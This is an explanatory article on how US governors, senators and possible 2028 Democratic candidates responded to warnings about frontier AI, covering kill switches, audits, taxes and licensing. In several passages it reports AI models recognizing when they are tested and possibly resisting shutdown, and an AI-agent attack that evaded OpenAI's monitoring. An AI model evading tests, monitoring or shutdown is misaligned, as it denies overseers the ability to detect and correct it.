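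Other recommendations would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which might encourage people like Jacob Coxon to give details after they leave. A surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors would fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service meant to give more people access to AI.

The most ambitious proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then builds even better AI. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their research. The scope of the cap is unclear. Newsom's office defined recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input," which could let a company avoid the cap by keeping one person nominally in charge. Johnson described the proposal more broadly as limits on using AI to design AI, which could restrict ordinary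 tools that help engineers write code.

Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged that the report moved the conversation forward on independent evaluation. Cuéllar had helped lead the expert group that Newsom formed after the 2024 veto, and that group also recommended outside evaluation.

### Who could shut down a model?

The proposed kill switch would require developers to prepare procedures for containing and shutting down their own models, have those procedures verified, and demonstrate that they work. It would also let state officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Johnson reported that the state's power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. Newsweek noted that the report describes a system with several layers rather than a simple on-off switch.

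Parag Amin, a lawyer whom Newsweek consulted, compared the requirement to making businesses keep fire extinguishers. The comparison suits the first part of the requirement, since most companies would want to be able to stop a dangerous model and it makes sense to check that they can before an emergency. It suits the second part less well, because a state order to shut down a product against its maker's wishes is more like a health inspector closing a restaurant whose owner may disagree about the danger.

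There is a good case for giving the state this power. Without it, officials who thought a company was ignoring an emergency would probably have to go to court, and courts usually act more slowly than AI agents. The July attack lasted about five days, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it roughly four months later, in the same week that the recommendations came out. He alleged that the company had misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards and monitoring in place. The lawsuit may lead to OpenAI being held responsible, but it came too late to interrupt the attack. It also gives some support to Trump's claim that governments already have legal power over AI companies.

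A shutdown order would also have problems. Officials can stop only what they know about, and most of their information would come from the company whose judgment they distrusted. If they acted on a false alarm, they could cut off a service that many businesses and public agencies rely on. Switching off a developer's computers also would not stop copies of the model running elsewhere, for example if the developer had released it for anyone to download or somebody had stolen it.

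A kill switch is also difficult to test. A company can show that it can cut the power to its servers, but a successful drill is weaker evidence that it could stop a model that is trying to avoid being stopped. Coxon had warned that models now recognize when someone is testing them. A kill switch would be most useful against a model that the developer still hosts and that somebody has caught misbehaving, and much less useful in the worst cases that people imagine when they hear the phrase.

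### No special session in time

The recommendations have no legal force until California's lawmakers turn them into law. No special session had taken place when the recommendations came out. Johnson reported that Newsom presented them as a blueprint for legislation during a visit to Washington. Lawmakers could introduce new bills when they returned to Sacramento on 7 December, but California's constitution normally requires them to wait 30 days before acting on a new bill in a regular session, and Newsom would leave office before that wait ended.

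Whether any of this becomes law therefore depends mostly on Becerra and the new Legislature. Becerra said in a written statement that he would move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law." Those are two of the main proposals. It is less clear how hard he would push for the others, such as state-set safety standards or a cap on recursive self-improvement, which AI companies may resist more.

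Newsom can fairly claim to have moved California from asking whether to regulate frontier AI more strictly to discussing how. If he runs for president in 2028, he can cite SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405 as laws he signed, but the kill switch only as something he proposed.

### What Shapiro asked for in Pittsburgh

Shapiro gave the keynote at the AI Horizons Summit, an annual conference where Pittsburgh's technology companies and universities promote the city as a center for AI. *Top AI leaders traded full-blown optimism for apprehension* (Crow, 2026) describes a much darker mood there than in earlier years. Protesters had chanted "data centers kill" outside that morning.

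"I want to be clear: I am not a doomer," Shapiro told the audience. He did not think it was inevitable that AI would take over the world or that someone would use it to kill people, but he had "real concerns." He cited AI's growing threat to cybersecurity and criticized companies that care more about "winning the race" than about the consequences.

Shapiro's position differed somewhat from both Coxon's and Trump's. His claim that disaster is not inevitable was weak enough that even Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had backed Coxon, would agree with it. But it let Shapiro ask for strict rules without defending anyone's prediction.

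He wanted the federal government to write and enforce rules that would require "independent, third-party oversight of frontier models," make the development of those models more transparent, and "prioritize safety above all else," according to WPXI's *‘I do have real concerns’* (2026). He said enforcement would ensure "a level playing field." This argument is the usual answer to David Sacks's challenge to the companies to slow down by themselves.

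Shapiro welcomed information from industry leaders but said that they "should not exclusively guide the regulatory process." This answers Vice President Vance, who suspected that the companies wanted regulation because it would benefit them. Vance's suspicion is a reason to keep the companies from writing the rules, but it isn't an argument against having any.

Shapiro also wanted the United States to push China for "practical guardrails" to reduce the risk to the public, according to Koscinski and Potter (2026), in *Shapiro calls on Trump to regulate artificial intelligence development*. An agreement that bound both countries would address much of Trump's argument about the race, but each side would need a way to check what the other was doing. Three days earlier, China's foreign ministry had criticized the calls for a slowdown. That was a discouraging sign, but agreeing on a few safety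 measures might be easier than agreeing to slow down.

Shapiro presented all this as a middle course between doing nothing and a moratorium, a legal halt to AI development. He had practical reasons to look for a compromise. He had spent years attracting technology companies to Pennsylvania, and he was speaking in a city where many people build robots and AI systems for a living. But he was also running for reelection in a state where many voters were angry about data centers.

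Shapiro's proposals for frontier models were close to Newsom's. Both wanted outsiders to examine the models and companies to be more open about how they build them. But Shapiro's speech created no new duties, whereas Newsom had a law to amend and an agency to instruct.

### Shapiro's earlier orders

Shapiro's executive orders on AI dealt with other problems. In September 2023 he signed one on how Pennsylvania's government uses generative AI. It set principles for state agencies and created a board to oversee their use of the technology. It was partly meant to get state employees to use more AI. At the same Pittsburgh summit in September 2025, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Positions Pennsylvania as a National Leader in Responsible AI*, he announced that qualified employees would have the most advanced set of generative AI tools of any state, building on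 an earlier trial of ChatGPT.

An order like this can keep a state employee from entering private records into a chatbot. It doesn't affect how OpenAI or Anthropic tests a new model, so it is weak evidence that Shapiro had already acted on the dangers he described in Pittsburgh.

Shapiro's second order, signed on 18 August 2026, three weeks before Coxon resigned, limits data centers in Pennsylvania. He had previously worked to bring them to the state. The day after signing, he told *CBS Mornings* that, from talking to constituents, he increasingly saw developers taking advantage of Pennsylvanians, and that he didn't want developers "running roughshod" over communities, according to CBS News' *Shapiro on placing guardrails on AI data centers in Pennsylvania* (2026). The order, whose title refers to protecting consumers from the impact of data centers, responded to local anger about the buildings,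 and the reasons for it don't depend on whether the AI inside them is safe.

In May, Pennsylvania sued the developer of Character.AI, a chatbot service, alleging that its chatbots had claimed to be medical professionals. Like Bonta's case against OpenAI, the lawsuit shows that a state can act against particular harms without a new AI law.

Shapiro will soon have more power to pass a law like SB 53 if he wants one. *Gov. Josh Shapiro lays out priorities with new mandate in Harrisburg* (Sweitzer, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both chambers of the state legislature in November and that Shapiro began planning what to do with his new mandate. Newsom's term, meanwhile, is ending. In September, Shapiro could say that Washington had to lead, but once Democrats control the legislature in January, voters might reasonably ask why Pennsylvania has no such law.

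### What a state cannot do

Both governors admitted that they needed Washington's help. Newsom called on Congress and Trump to adopt California's rules, or at least to treat them as a minimum that other states could build on. States had been more active than Washington, but Sloan (2026) pointed out in *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* that states have limited power over a technology that spans the country and the globe.

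Pennsylvania has less leverage over AI developers than California does. A company with its headquarters, staff and computers in California cannot easily ignore the state's rules, and if it changes how it tests a model there, customers everywhere benefit. Newsom therefore had some justification for speaking of a national model. Pennsylvania has valuable customers and universities but few of the companies that build frontier models, so a developer that disliked its rules could more easily avoid the state.

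Even California can do little to control a developer in China, or a model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. If its rules became very costly, companies might move some of their research to another state, though moving thousands of specialists would be hard. The Trump administration was already trying to overturn state AI laws in court, so developers could not be sure how long a new California requirement would last.

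Shapiro asked for guardrails with China, but neither he nor Newsom could negotiate them. The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and leaves that power to the federal government.

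## What did Senators Ossoff, Kelly and Gallego propose?

Of the three senators in Colvin's article, Mark Kelly of Arizona had the most detailed proposal, a bill that would tax large technology companies and spend the money on workers. Jon Ossoff of Georgia and Ruben Gallego, Arizona's other senator, talked more about catastrophe, but in September Ossoff offered a list of aims and Gallego asked for a new committee. All three were in the minority party, so they needed Republican votes to pass anything in the Senate.

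### Ossoff's list for "a capable president"

Ossoff listed most of his proposals in one sentence of his rally speech. He said a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs," defend the country against bioterrorism, demand legislation from Congress and "lead the world toward an AI treaty." The list gives no detail about how any of these measures would work. It was also partly a complaint about Trump. In the version Ossoff posted on Substack, the next sentence is "But President Trump is compromised."

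The most concrete proposal was for inspectors. The federal government already keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, but Congress gave them the right to be there by law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. Without a new law, a president would therefore probably have needed OpenAI's permission to send inspectors there. That might have been easy to get in September, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were both asking for the government's involvement, but OpenAI could have withdrawn it later.

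Inspectors inside a lab would not have to wait until a model was nearly ready for release, so they could see things that the voluntary checks in Trump's June order might miss. But OpenAI itself reportedly missed the July attack while it was happening, and an outsider who knew its systems less well could have missed it too.

Inspectors would also need good tests. Eight days after Ossoff's speech, the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argued that frontier AI was exposing the limits of today's testing systems. If models can tell when someone is testing them, as Jacob Coxon said, a government inspector has the same problem as the company. But inspectors can also read the records of what AI agents did, interview employees in private and check whether a closed test environment is really closed, and none of these methods depends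 on a model behaving naturally while it is watched.

The bioterrorism item is the least controversial, and the Trump administration already agreed with part of it. *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, called for institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The administration can attach conditions like this to federal grants, but it would probably need Congress to impose the same duty on every private buyer and supplier. Ossoff did not say which defenses he thought were missing.

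It is also unclear what legislation he wanted Trump to demand. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, written the day after the rally, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of bills in the two chambers to regulate the industry or help it grow. As a senator, he could write a bill himself, but he probably wanted Trump to demand one because Republican leaders had little reason to hold a vote on a Democrat's bill during a campaign and would have found a request from Trump hard to ignore.

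A treaty would be the hardest part. The president would have to negotiate it and two-thirds of the senators present would have to approve it, so it would need support from both parties. It would also need a way to catch cheating, which is harder with AI models than with missiles because anyone can secretly copy a model onto another computer. Governments would have a better chance of monitoring the very large data centers used for training, because those are difficult to hide. Ossoff did not say which countries should sign or which activities they should give up. But like the guardrails that Shapiro wanted to agree on with China, a treaty would at least address Trump's argument about the race.

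Neither Ossoff's sentence nor Colvin's article mentioned a bill by Ossoff, although Colvin reported that Kelly was about to introduce one. As of early December, no federal law required inspectors in AI labs. The closest proposal was the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

### Kelly's taxes on AI companies

Kelly had been working on his idea since September 2025, when he published AI for America, a roadmap centered on a federal fund for workers called the AI Horizon Fund. His press release, *Kelly Releases AI for America*, described the fund as "fueled by contributions from leading AI companies." He was friendly toward the companies at the time. In an interview that month, which his office excerpted in *Kelly Discusses his New AI for America Roadmap*, he called the fund "a partnership" between the public and the businesses that build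 AI or profit from it.

Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced on 24 September 2026, replaced "contributions" with taxes. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), the largest technology companies would pay new taxes on their digital advertising revenue, on the use of AI, and on the "excess profits" of AI firms. Congress would start the AI Horizon Fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay to the Treasury over time. A council of AI experts, including people from labor, higher education and workforce development, would oversee the fund.

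The money would pay for training for jobs that rely on human judgment, trust and physical presence, and for programs that help people start small businesses. It would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's previous wage for 26 weeks. Someone who had earned $1,000 a week would get at least $750 a week, or $19,500 in total, unless the bill sets a maximum. In many states, benefits replace less than half of a typical worker's wage.

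Kelly's office estimated in 2025 that there could be 12 million "job transitions" by 2030, as demand for labor grows in some fields and shrinks in others. Divided equally among them, the fund's initial $30 billion would come to only $2,500 each. Many people who change jobs need no help, but the fund would still depend on the taxes. How much they would raise is uncertain, and Kelly's office did not immediately answer when Roll Call asked for an annual estimate.

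### What exactly would the usage tax measure?

Leahey (2026), a columnist for Bloomberg Tax, pointed out that the bill's tax on AI use applies to "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data. Kilobytes measure the size of a file, not how much work a computer did to produce it.

Roll Call's description suggests that the tax would count the data a model generates. If so, a chatbot's answer of roughly 1,700 words would count as one 10-kilobyte unit, since plain English text takes up about one byte per character. A detailed 5-megabyte image would count as 500 units, so at any single rate the tax on it would be 500 times as much, even if the model made it in a few seconds. A model that worked for hours on a mathematical problem and returned a one-page proof would generate less than half a unit, unless the tax also covered the text it wrote for itself along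 the way.

The bill is supposed to make companies pay for disrupting people's work, but an AI system that replaces an accountant may produce very little data, while one that makes funny videos produces a great deal and may replace nobody. Leahey argued in his column that the bill's link between the technology and economic harm is weak.

Bytes measure the wrong thing, but Kelly may have had a sensible reason for choosing them, because they are easy to count and the same for every company. Most proposals for a usage tax count tokens, and different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of them. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, the president of the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, had asked in May how anyone would "actually identify one token," according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

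### Who would end up paying?

The tax on excess profits would, for now, miss some of the companies that voters probably have in mind. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable (Ramzanali, 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*), so they pay no federal corporate income tax and would owe no excess profits tax either. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits, partly from selling the computing power and chips behind AI, and would be much better targets if the bill counts them as AI firms. The advertising tax would also fall mainly on established companies such as Alphabet and Meta, whether or not the ads had anything to do with AI.

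The usage tax would reach the unprofitable developers, but they might pass it on to their customers. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, which appeared before Kelly's bill, makes this point about taxes on tokens. These taxes fall on productive and wasteful uses alike, and because businesses use AI to make other things, the cost can spread across the economy. The paper also argues that a tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down, since a sharp drop in AI use would reduce revenue. Kelly's fund needs the money, so the bill would be a poor way to slow development.

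There is a good argument for taxing AI in some form. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, Ramzanali writes, and the law taxes income from capital more lightly. If AI moves income from workers to company owners, the government could collect less just as more people need its help. Kelly's bill would replace some of that revenue. A general increase in corporate taxes would too, and it wouldn't require defining a unit of AI.

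A broader objection is that Kelly wants to pay for a disaster that has not happened. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) noted in late October that widespread unemployment caused by AI had not yet appeared. Kelly's supporters answer that this is the time to prepare. In *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Senator Mark Kelly, 2026), Jason Goldman, whom Newsom had named an AI adviser the day before Kelly introduced the bill, said he worked on internet platforms early in his career and "watched policy arrive years after the consequences did." Better unemployment benefits would also help people who lost their jobs for other reasons, so that part of the plan would be useful even if the fears about AI proved wrong.

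### Many endorsements and no co-sponsors

Kelly's long list of supporters includes the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, former Microsoft president Jon Shirley, and Gene Sperling, an economist who advised three Democratic presidents. Most people on the list are union leaders, Democratic officials or Arizonans. The list shows that Kelly had consulted the groups a Democratic presidential candidate would need, though these supporters cannot vote for his proposal in the Senate.

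Kelly's bill had no Senate co-sponsors when Roll Call covered it a day after he introduced it. He had earlier said he expected both parties to support a bill on the problems AI was causing, including higher electricity bills, according to MeriTalk's *Kelly Urges Congress to Act on AI Regulation*. He thought then that a dedicated fund could also keep utilities from charging customers for the new power plants and lines that AI needs. The 2026 bill concentrates on workers and leaves out electricity costs, the problem that most worries people near data centers.

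On 23 October Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, introduced a rival bill, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, co-sponsored it with Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren. It would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Blake reported that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. Kelly's plan would pay a set share of a worker's wage for half a year, whereas Wyden's would do more in a long recession. Schumer's support suggests that the party's leaders preferred to improve an existing program, though they could still support Kelly's taxes later.

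Kelly's three taxes look moderate next to the bill that Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, proposed in June. Under that bill, any AI company that sells more than $200 million a year would pay a tax once, in stock, giving the government half of the company. Sanders's bill also had no co-sponsors. For the public to get much out of either plan, AI companies would need to do very well.

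The Constitution also requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House of Representatives. The Senate can attach its taxes to a House bill instead, but that again requires the majority's cooperation. Kelly's bill had not become law by early December. If both chambers do not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and Kelly would have to introduce it again.

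The bill does little about the dangers that set off the September alarm. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation*, described it as regulation, but it mostly collects money and spends it, and a company that paid in full could still lose control of a model. Kelly did criticize Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson for not taking those dangers seriously, in a Senate floor speech on 22 September that Blog for Arizona's *In a Senate Floor Speech* (2026) reported. His 2025 roadmap also discussed safety and public trust, but the part he turned into a bill was the worker fund.

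### What could Gallego's committee do?

Gallego used the strongest language of the three. "I worry about this as a true existential threat," he told the television channel MSNOW, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. In Blog for Arizona's *Gallego Warns AI Could Become 'Monster on the Loose'* (2026), he warned that the most serious risks were arriving faster than Congress was prepared to confront them. He proposed a much milder remedy that month, asking the Senate's Republican leaders to set up a select committee on AI as soon as possible.

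A select committee is a group of senators that the Senate creates for a particular subject, often for a limited time. The Senate can create one by passing a resolution, which doesn't need approval from the House or the president. The resolution also sets the committee's powers, which vary widely. The committee that investigated the Watergate scandal in 1973 could force witnesses to testify and hand over documents, but it could only recommend new laws. The Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, can also write bills and send them to the full Senate.

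An AI committee with subpoena power could question company executives under oath, which Ossoff also wanted, and demand records of incidents such as the July attack. It could not order a company to switch off a model or make a law by itself. If a company refused to hand over documents, the Senate might have to go to court, which could take months.

Gallego wanted the committee mainly to get laws passed faster, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026). AI bills can go to several Senate committees, including those for commerce, the courts and the military, so a single committee might save some time. But this works only if the Senate gives it the power to write bills, and the existing committees would have to share or give up some of their authority, which their leaders rarely like to do.

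Those committees can already hold hearings on AI, issue subpoenas and write bills, so a skeptic could say that the Senate needs agreement, not another committee. A new one would need time to hire staff and learn the subject, and senators who wanted to avoid a difficult vote could cite its work as a reason to wait. But AI changes quickly and is hard to understand, so a few senators who studied it full-time with expert staff would probably write better laws than senators who also have to cover other subjects.

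Colvin reported Gallego's request but no answer from the Republican leaders. On 25 November the committee was still only a proposal, and Gallego had added bolder proposals. He wanted Congress to outlaw AI that trains itself and to require safety checks on new models before release. He also called for a deal with China and Russia like an arms-control agreement. This is close to Ossoff's treaty, except that Gallego named the countries he wanted in it.

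A ban on AI that trains itself, like the cap that California's experts had recommended a week earlier, would address the fear that AI will improve itself faster than people can follow. Such a ban would be difficult to write. Developers already use AI models to produce training examples and grade other models' answers, so a broad ban could make much of their ordinary work illegal. A ban limited to cases where no human takes part would have the same loophole as a narrow cap. Gallego proposed these ideas for the Congress that would meet in January 2027.

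## How did the other possible candidates respond, and how much had changed?

As of 23 August, less than four weeks before Colvin described a race to respond, most possible candidates were avoiding the subject of AI's gravest risks. Otterbein and Thompson (2026), in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*, asked nearly 20 of them about the race with China, a moratorium on data centers, and Bernie Sanders's call to halt AI development. About half did not reply, including Newsom, former Vice President Kamala Harris and former Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg. Only one directly answered the question about Sanders.

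Some Democratic strategists were already frustrated. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, called the party "overly cautious" and worried that Vice President Vance might endorse a data center moratorium before most Democrats did. Earlier that month, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) had criticized the party for giving voters almost no idea what it would do about AI, though it conceded that parties seldom write new platforms for midterms. On 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Winsor's *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (2026) still found party leaders "remarkably reluctant" to take up an issue that strategists thought was ideal for them.

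But that was already changing. Within about a day of Coxon's post, at least 22 elected politicians had replied by calling for legislation, according to a count on X reproduced in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026). All but three were Democrats. They included at least five possible presidential candidates: Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, Representative Ro Khanna of California, and Senators Mark Kelly, Chris Murphy of Connecticut and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland.

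"Race" is therefore a fair word for the speed of the response, and Colvin could have dated its start to more than a week before her article. These replies came five days before Trump called the warnings a hoax, so like Ossoff's speech they can't have been a reaction to his posts. They are weaker evidence of a change in policy, because replying to a post that millions of people are reading takes a politician very little effort, and several of the people who replied had been working on AI for months.

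### Obama's advice

Barack Obama warned on Thursday 10 September that AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and could be dangerous if the country did not get on top of it, according to Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026). He was speaking at a private fundraiser with Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House. He urged Jeffries to put together a framework for a public conversation about AI if Democrats won the House and made him speaker. He also wanted the party's 2028 candidates to make AI a central issue and to have a very clear plan.

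The plan Obama described covered much more than the danger of extinction. In the transcript his office released and Fortune quoted, he said he would offer voters a plan for safety and another for keeping children from being "corrupted" by AI. He said he would also work out "in very concrete ways" which places and jobs AI might hit and how the government should respond.

This was sensible political advice because it did not depend on any prediction about superintelligence. A voter who thinks Coxon is wrong may still worry about a child using a chatbot or about losing an accounting job. By early December, though, different politicians were best known for different parts of such a plan. Kelly had a bill on jobs, Newsom and Pritzker had signed laws on the safety of frontier models, and Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey had endorsed a proposal about children and technology.

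Jeffries said on television that Sunday that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" on AI, as ABC News reported in *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). The replies to Coxon came before Obama's remarks, which the public did not learn of until the weekend, so Obama does not seem to have caused the party's change of tone.

Obama was also an unlikely person to lead a revolt against the technology industry. During his 2007 presidential campaign, he went to Google's headquarters to announce his commitment to using technology. Michael Scherer recalled the visit in an *Atlantic* article excerpted in Political Wire's *Democrats’ Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026). Scherer dated the party's turn against the industry to January 2025, when technology billionaires appeared behind Trump at his second inauguration. If he is right, Coxon's warning reached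 Democrats who already distrusted the companies.

In *The Real Reason Obama’s Harsh Warning to Dems About AI*, Sargent (2026) thought most Democrats already had more or less the right position on AI but were arguing for it too narrowly to convey what was at stake. That criticism fits many of them in August, when their answers to Axios were mostly about data centers and electricity bills. It fits Pritzker less well, because he had signed a law on catastrophic risks two months before Coxon resigned.

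### Pritzker and the Illinois audit law

Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, three days before the earliest date given for the attack on Hugging Face. Its duties apply to the largest AI developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with enormous computing power. They must publish a framework explaining how they identify and assess catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model helping someone make a biological or nuclear weapon (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

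Much of this resembles California's SB 53, but Illinois is stricter in two ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also pay for an independent audit every year, a requirement that California dropped from SB 53. New York's law required only one audit, when a developer first became large enough for the law to apply.

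The audits check only whether a company has followed its own safety framework, as Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, pointed out. A company could take every precaution it promised, pass its audit and still release a dangerous model. Wisor wanted outsiders to judge how risky a model was and whether it was ready for release.

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, made nearly the opposite complaint, that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standards. Both criticisms are reasonable but hard to satisfy together. An auditor who only checks a company's promises has a fairly objective job but may miss a danger that nobody wrote down, and looking for any danger requires much more judgment.

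The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that barely reaches the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. Bad publicity after a failed audit might worry these companies more.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed Illinois's SB 315 before it passed in May, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). Vance's "Trojan horse" suspicion fits this law poorly, because it exempts smaller developers and so does little to protect the leading companies from start-ups. Illinois Republicans evidently did not share his suspicion, since the bill passed the state House unanimously and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

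The law starts to apply in January 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster dates the first audits to 2028. Dougherty says the whole law starts on 1 January 2028, but that is probably the date for the audits. Either way, the law did not yet apply in September 2026, so Pritzker could cite it but had no results to show.

He did more after Coxon resigned. On 22 September he signed an order creating an Illinois AI Cabinet, in which the heads of state agencies and outside experts will assess risks to residents and critical infrastructure. Armentrout, in *Pritzker assembling Illinois Artificial Intelligence Cabinet to assess possible AI threats*, reported that the group would also evaluate possible regulations, and that Pritzker would name its members "in the coming weeks." Pritzker was asking for advice, as Newsom did in the kill switch part of his order, but he gave his experts no list of specific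 measures to study.

Pritzker then asked Washington to adopt the Illinois law as the starting point for a national plan. In *March Us Toward the Summit, Not the Chasm* (Pritzker, 2026), an article published on 30 September, he also called for "serious negotiations" with allies and adversaries over AI's existential risks, with the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 as the model. He said Trump had missed a chance to begin them when Xi Jinping visited the White House the week before.

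That treaty is encouraging in one way, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it during the Cold War. But it let countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, and mainly stopped others from getting any. A similar AI treaty would put few limits on the United States and China, which have the most advanced models.

In the same article, Pritzker asked politicians of both parties to reject election spending by AI companies. He is a billionaire who has largely paid for his own campaigns, so he would lose less by this than most of his rivals would. By 9 November he had included AI safety, along with privacy and data centers, in a 200-point agenda for the incoming Democratic Congress, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* (2026).

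### A regulator like the one for airplanes

Buttigieg's position changed more visibly than anyone else's. He did not answer Axios in August, but three weeks later, on 13 September, he told NBC's *Meet the Press* that "of course" AI poses a threat to humanity, and he called for federal regulation like that of nuclear energy or aviation. Beeton noted that Buttigieg has fewer ways to announce a policy because he holds no office. He can't sign an order or introduce a bill.

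Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, gave more detail. He wanted a federal agency like those that regulate nuclear power and airplanes, and criminal penalties for anyone who releases a model without certification. He also asked for hearings with researchers such as Coxon and for legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

Both men were describing licensing, which is much stricter than the disclosure laws in California and Illinois. Those laws let a company release a model as long as it reports the risks and keeps its promises, whereas under licensing it needs the government's approval first. Buttigieg knows the aviation version well because the department he ran included the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve a new airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers.

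Airplanes are easier to certify than AI models. Engineers know much about why airplanes crash, and an airplane doesn't behave differently because an inspector is on board. Even so, the Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing's own employees to check the 737 Max, and two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A new AI agency would probably depend even more on the expertise of the companies it regulates.

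Khanna's penalties also apply only when somebody releases a model, so like the voluntary checks in Trump's June order, they would have come too late for the attack on Hugging Face. The nuclear comparison fits better here because a power company needs the government's permission to build and run a reactor, long before it sells any electricity. To cover the July attack, an AI license would have to apply to training and internal testing, which the companies would find much more intrusive than rules that apply only at release.

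Murphy also wanted a regulator, but he mostly described what it would achieve. He accused AI companies of being in a "blind race to build a death machine first" and said a regulatory system that lets research continue safely could "easily" solve the problem. "Easily" is hard to defend, because a regulator can make a company stop but can't supply a method for controlling superintelligence, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had just admitted that his own company did not have one. Murphy's hostility to the companies was not new. By August he had written about a trip to Silicon Valley and dismissed talk of ethical AI there as "just whitewash."

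### Data centers, children and older records

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York had taken her main position months before the September alarm. In the spring, she was pushing for a moratorium on new data centers, and at a congressional hearing she held up jars of brown water that she said came from a Georgia county where Meta had built a data center, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. In August, she and Khanna were the only possible candidates who had expressed support, to varying degrees, for pausing data center construction.

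A moratorium would directly address complaints about water and electricity. It would also slow AI development somewhat, since better models usually need more computing power. But it wouldn't make any existing model safer, and developers could keep training in the data centers they already had or build new ones abroad.

Other possible candidates wanted the companies to pay more of the costs. Van Hollen and Booker supported a bill to make data centers cover their own energy costs. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, wanted faster permits for new projects and wanted the largest cloud companies to pay for upgrades to the energy system. Pritzker had revoked Illinois's tax breaks for data centers, reversing his own earlier policy as Shapiro had with his order in Pennsylvania. These measures might keep household bills down, but they have almost nothing to do with the risks Coxon described.

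Booker's endorsement on children also came before September. In June he backed "Kids Over Click," a proposal from a Democratic policy project called Project 2029 (Hallas, 2026, *Rising Democrats back new Big Tech proposal for Project 2029*). This made him one of the few possible candidates who had already acted on the second item on Obama's list.

Harris has the oldest record on frontier AI in this group. As vice president, she led the American delegation to the first global AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, and announced the creation of the US AI Safety Institute there, according to Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI*. The Trump administration kept the institute but removed "safety" from its name. Harris could argue that she took the danger seriously long before doing so was popular, though voters might ask why she declined to answer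 Axios about it in August.

Sloan reported that Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, formed a bipartisan group of governors on AI because of federal inaction. A group like this could help states write similar rules, so that companies would not face a different law in each state. The group cannot make those rules itself, so its members would still have to get them through their own legislatures.

Colvin's article left out some of the best-known possible candidates. On 1 December, *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) profiled five leading Democrats: Newsom, Ossoff, Ocasio-Cortez, Harris and Buttigieg. Only Newsom and Ossoff were in Colvin's article. Colvin chose people who had done something that week, so her examples make the whole field look a little more active than it was.

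### Counting posts and press releases

Upswing, a research firm, tried to measure the change across the field. From 1 January to 15 October 2026, it tracked nearly 30,000 posts on X from 38 accounts tied to 21 possible Democratic candidates, and 3,868 press releases from 16 of them who held office. Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X over that period and nearly tripled in press releases. Technology became the second most common topic in the releases, behind jobs and the economy.

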